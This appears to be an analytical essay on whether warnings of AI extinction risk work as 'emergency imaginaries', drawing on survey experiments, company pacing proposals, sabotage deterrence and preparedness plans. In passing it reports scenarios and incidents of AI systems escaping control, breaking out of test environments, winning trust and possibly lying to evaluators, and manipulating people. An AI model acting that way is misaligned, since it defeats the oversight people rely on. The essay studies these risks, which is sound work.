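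Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that extinction warnings distract from other AI harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Their examples show that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, but not what those governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

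*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the claim in its title on the public between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants comprised 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

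Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim also predicts that people will care less about immediate harms. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

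| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
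| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study fits the distraction claim. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

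These experiments measure public opinion after people read a few headlines. They do not measure effects on policy agendas, research budgets or officials' time. Survey respondents do not have to choose between issues, as a minister who can pass only one bill this year does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, report that communication about extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings are unlikely to displace much public concern about other issues. Any serious competition between issues would be among officials and funders, and the evidence for that consists mostly of examples.

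### Whether the danger is real

Critics also object to where the warnings come from. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the narrative has little to do with scientific consensus and came from "particular corridors of power", and the people who promote it most loudly are building the systems they warn about. This is a good reason to examine their claims carefully, especially those that nobody outside their companies can confirm. But the warnings could still be true even if the people making them profit from them. Executives can also profit from denying a danger, as Swoboda and colleagues note of the tobacco and energy industries. Many who signed the 2023 statement were academics and others who may not have stood to profit from the warnings.

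The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the problem. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, warned managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and on 28 January 1986 the shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. Boisjoly's warning, too, described a disaster that had not happened in order to make people act. Price picked a case in which the warning was right, which is also a weakness of Calhoun's examples. Price acknowledges that the case differs from AGI, since the engineers had designed the part that failed and AGI is not about to launch.

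Price uses the NASA case to argue that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. People who want to set extinction aside would then have to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just that those who warn of it argue badly.

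One objection is that anyone could demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny. In a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Bareis and colleagues distrust such numbers, with some reason, but Price's argument fails only if the experts are wrong by a factor of many thousands.

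Critics make a stronger case when they challenge the account of how AI would cause extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a system could get what it needed by trading on financial markets and manipulating people. Their answer relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything. Even a superb planner would need working power stations and chip factories, conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing from the academic papers. The danger depends partly on how long a system would need human help and whether people would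 notice in time to withhold it.

Bareis and colleagues show that many published arguments for extinction risk are weak. This is a reason to trust those papers less, but it is not evidence against the risk itself. Bareis and colleagues' conclusion that the scenarios are closer to wishful worries than to plausible futures therefore goes further than their review supports.

The further a scenario departs from what people already know, the less it can justify. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. That danger involves a known system in a familiar world, so people can work out which safeguards would help. With superintelligence, they have to guess at both the system and the society around it. A superintelligence scenario can justify testing new models, watching for particular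 abilities and making sure people can halt development, but it is a poor basis for detailed rules or for confidence that only one remedy will work.

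## How well the concepts fit AI warnings and policy

Neither Calhoun nor Anderson had AI in mind, so their concepts may fit AI warnings only in part. The warnings have become more specific since the one-sentence statement of 2023. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own work, and some had published plans.

### Where the emergency imaginary fits

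Urgency is the easiest feature to find. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

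The letter also describes a closing window for action. Its signatories want "the option to buy time", which recalls the interval in Anderson's account of emergencies. But aid workers act fast to relieve an emergency, whereas the signatories want governments to act fast to slow AI development.

Humanitarians give every sufferer an equal claim to care, and AI warnings likewise treat humanity as one population. This is accurate for extinction, because everyone would die. It is less accurate about who would bear the burdens of prevention and who gets to decide. A country with no leading AI company has no lead that a slowdown could erode, but it may wait longer for AI's benefits. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of processors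 to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The concept of expert management also fits. The July letter says that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Experts can measure what a system can do, but how much risk to accept is a political question. Calhoun's worry about managers applies if those experts also answer it.

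### Where it fits badly

Calhoun's emergencies interrupt a normal order that people expect to get back. Extinction would end that order permanently, and even successful prevention would not restore it, because people would have to keep AI under control for as long as it existed. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Because this task has no end date, it does not fit the idea of an emergency as a brief exception, and "catastrophic imaginary" is the better term for the danger. Calhoun's concept still describes the demand to act now.

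AI warnings also lack the distance between observer and emergency that Calhoun describes. His audiences watched from rich countries and often did not see their own part in the causes. Many of the people who warn about AI are building it, and the July signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They would be among the victims, and they know things about the systems that outsiders don't. They also have money at stake. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay on pacing came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

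People who warn about AI also present the danger as something humans cause, rather than a natural event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The July signatories blame competition, which pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

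Competition can still become an excuse. If every company has to race because the others are racing, none has to explain why it joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, and so pushes its rivals to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy. Calhoun's criticism still applies here in a weaker form, because people admit that human choices cause the danger but describe those choices as forced.

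### Slow danger, sudden reaction

Suddenness is harder to judge, because only some AI scenarios are sudden. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two slower ones. One is "gradual disempowerment", a term Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025 for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes effectively irreversible, even if no AI system seizes power.

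Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario combines several lesser harms: manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Each harm weakens society's ability to cope with the others, until society collapses.

Gradual disempowerment resembles Calhoun's account of AIDS, in which the emergency made lasting changes to work and family life easy to miss. People who watch only for a sudden takeover could overlook gradual disempowerment in the same way. It shows that a catastrophe can be irreversible without being sudden. It need not end in extinction, however, since people might survive for a long time without much say in how they live.

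Jedlička objects that people in both scenarios hardly resist, and that the feedback in them only makes things worse. Historically, workers have organised against disruptive machines, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, possibly between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people whose jobs it has taken.

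He also proposes the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. The social change could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it. This idea is close to Anderson's puzzle about how a future that doesn't exist can cause action in the present. It also means that the abrupt change is in how people react to AI rather than in AI itself.

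The historical cases support only part of this argument. They suggest that passive acceptance is unlikely, but the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so resistance does not guarantee rescue. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. By his definition, anticipation has to become strong enough to redirect AI development or governance, and the 2026 calls for a slowdown had not clearly done that by December.

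### Slowing AI as precaution

Amodei's November plan is the closest match to precaution. He wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. He considers its ordinary uses harmless, such as having a model write code to filter data, but thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the most advanced models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

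Anthropic is taking two smaller steps of its own. It will try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so it was anticipatory action in Anderson's sense.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the two waiting periods assume that companies observe the waiting periods throughout the rapid phase of progress.

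| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued during it. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

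Amodei and Lifland both reason in a precautionary way, but they disagree about how much precaution is needed. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, and believes that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. They disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and about whether China would agree to slow down. Waiting two or three months makes sense if learning to build it safely takes a year or two, but achieves little if it takes ten years.

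Anderson describes precaution as limiting a process from outside. Amodei, however, proposes limits on his own industry, and his plan would put independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. This could give regulators better evidence than they usually get about a new technology, if the evaluators stay independent of the companies.

### The threat of sabotage

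In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a much more aggressive response, in which states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. They could degrade a training run with a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, strike data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

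The sabotage would be preemption, since it would come before the rival's system had done any harm and would change the conditions under which it could. The threat of sabotage is better described as deterrence, because it is meant to persuade governments not to make the bid. If it works, no sabotage takes place.

This threat is less stable than the nuclear threat it is modelled on. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but an AI project approaches superintelligence gradually, inside buildings that rivals can't easily inspect. A government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether another had gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend communicating the steps of escalation clearly, being more open about data centres and building them far from cities. Without such measures, deterrence could easily turn into preemption, with the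 unpredictable consequences that Anderson saw in Iraq.

Fear of extinction is only one motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would feel threatened whether a state lost control of its AI or kept control and used it to dominate others. A government could therefore say it attacked a data centre to protect humanity when it was mainly protecting its own power.

### Preparing for disasters that people could survive

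*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to three dangers: an AI system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. It recommends a dedicated emergency unit, hotlines with trained staff, auditors inside AI companies, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. The paper uses "preparedness" more broadly than Anderson does, to cover predicting and preventing emergencies as well as coping with them.

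Governments and companies had adopted parts of this by late 2026. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in November, commits its signatories to information sharing and early warning systems. AI companies that signed it also promised ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These promises are mostly voluntary. Wasil and colleagues wanted drills because a hotline or an off switch is much more useful if people have practised with it.

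Such capacities could limit the damage from a large cyberattack or an engineered disease. Recovery depends on survivors who still have food, hospitals and some kind of government. Extinction leaves no survivors, so preparedness can help against it only indirectly, by stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

Wasil and colleagues' own story of lost control shows how little time there might be to respond. In it, a company has a system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system is dangerous, but the company uses it internally because it fears a less careful competitor. The system wins the trust of many employees, and evaluators doubt they could tell if it was lying. By the time anyone declared an emergency, the people and computers needed for the response might already be compromised. Most of the useful work against this danger therefore has to be done beforehand, as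 precaution.

### Scenarios and real incidents

That story is an example of what Anderson calls imagination. A better-known example is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 through the AI Futures Project. It follows an AI race between the United States and China and has two endings, one of which is human extinction. The group has also run tabletop exercises in which people act out the decisions of governments and AI companies. Like Dark Winter, these exercises are examples of what Anderson calls performance, and Lifland's estimates are an example of calculation.

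A scenario or exercise can show how one decision might lead to another, such as how fear of a competitor could push a company to skip a test, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Jedlička finds AI 2027 closer to plausible than the gradual scenarios in one respect, because it includes conflict between states.

Since the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026, people who warn about AI have been able to cite events as well as scenarios. The break-ins are evidence that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, which would require far greater abilities and the failure of every attempt to stop it. In Anderson's terms, the break-ins are early signs of a disaster that may be incubating.

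Journalists quickly connected the July letter with these events. A caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as following a security incident at OpenAI. The break-in probably brought the letter a bigger audience, but the letter's main statement is based on a forecast about automated research and does not mention the incident.

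### Has urgency displaced ordinary politics?

Elaine Scarry warned that claims of emergency can crowd out debate. The American response to AI shows little sign of this. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Calhoun had noticed the same gap between talk and action in the response to AIDS.

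Not everyone in politics and business deferred to the warnings. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that these companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models could not.

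Sacks's argument is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply to advanced models with significantly greater capabilities and so exclude most small custom models. It is stronger against the compulsory assessments and audits, which could keep new competitors out of the top tier. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

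Amodei uses urgency to argue for more lawmaking. He writes that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence.

The power to block training could reduce the role of ordinary politics. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Officials would have to judge harms that had not yet happened, often with evidence from the company concerned. Stockdale raised a similar problem about preemptive policing, though a company that has to delay a model loses much less than a suspect who goes to prison.

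Internationally, calls for urgent action on AI have gone through ordinary diplomacy. In September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Barbados he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable in the way makers of aircraft and medicines are, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A year is a short time for so many countries to negotiate a framework, but it is several times longer than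 the waits Amodei proposes between generations of AI.

The signatories of the Paris declaration, also known as the Paris Call, adopted the language of emergency without accepting the obligations that would normally go with it. Nine governments and nine companies signed the text on 9 November. It refers to the "urgency" of "tangible and immediate results" but sets no deadline. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth.

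The geographer Stephanie Wakefield, by contrast, fears that panic will bring too much control. In *Frontier Panic*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Wakefield (2026) argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main object of apocalyptic thinking. Climate scientists drew planetary boundaries around a "safe operating space for humanity", and AI companies now set capability thresholds. In both cases, she writes, experts place catastrophe beyond a line and claim the authority to keep everyone else behind it. She worries that guardrails will stifle experimentation and turn AI into a service that a few companies administer.

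Wakefield's question about who draws the line is a good one, and it applies to any plan that relies on AI companies' own tests. But the similarity between climate and AI warnings doesn't show that either danger is exaggerated. Climate change is real, and Wakefield grants that AI safety rests partly on real risks. She compares stories of rogue AI to speculative catastrophes that had not occurred, although her essay opens with a model that had broken out of its test environment. She also warns of catastrophe herself when she writes that the "ultimate apocalypse" for America would be the loss of the frontier, and that the chance to experiment is a brief opening that may soon close.
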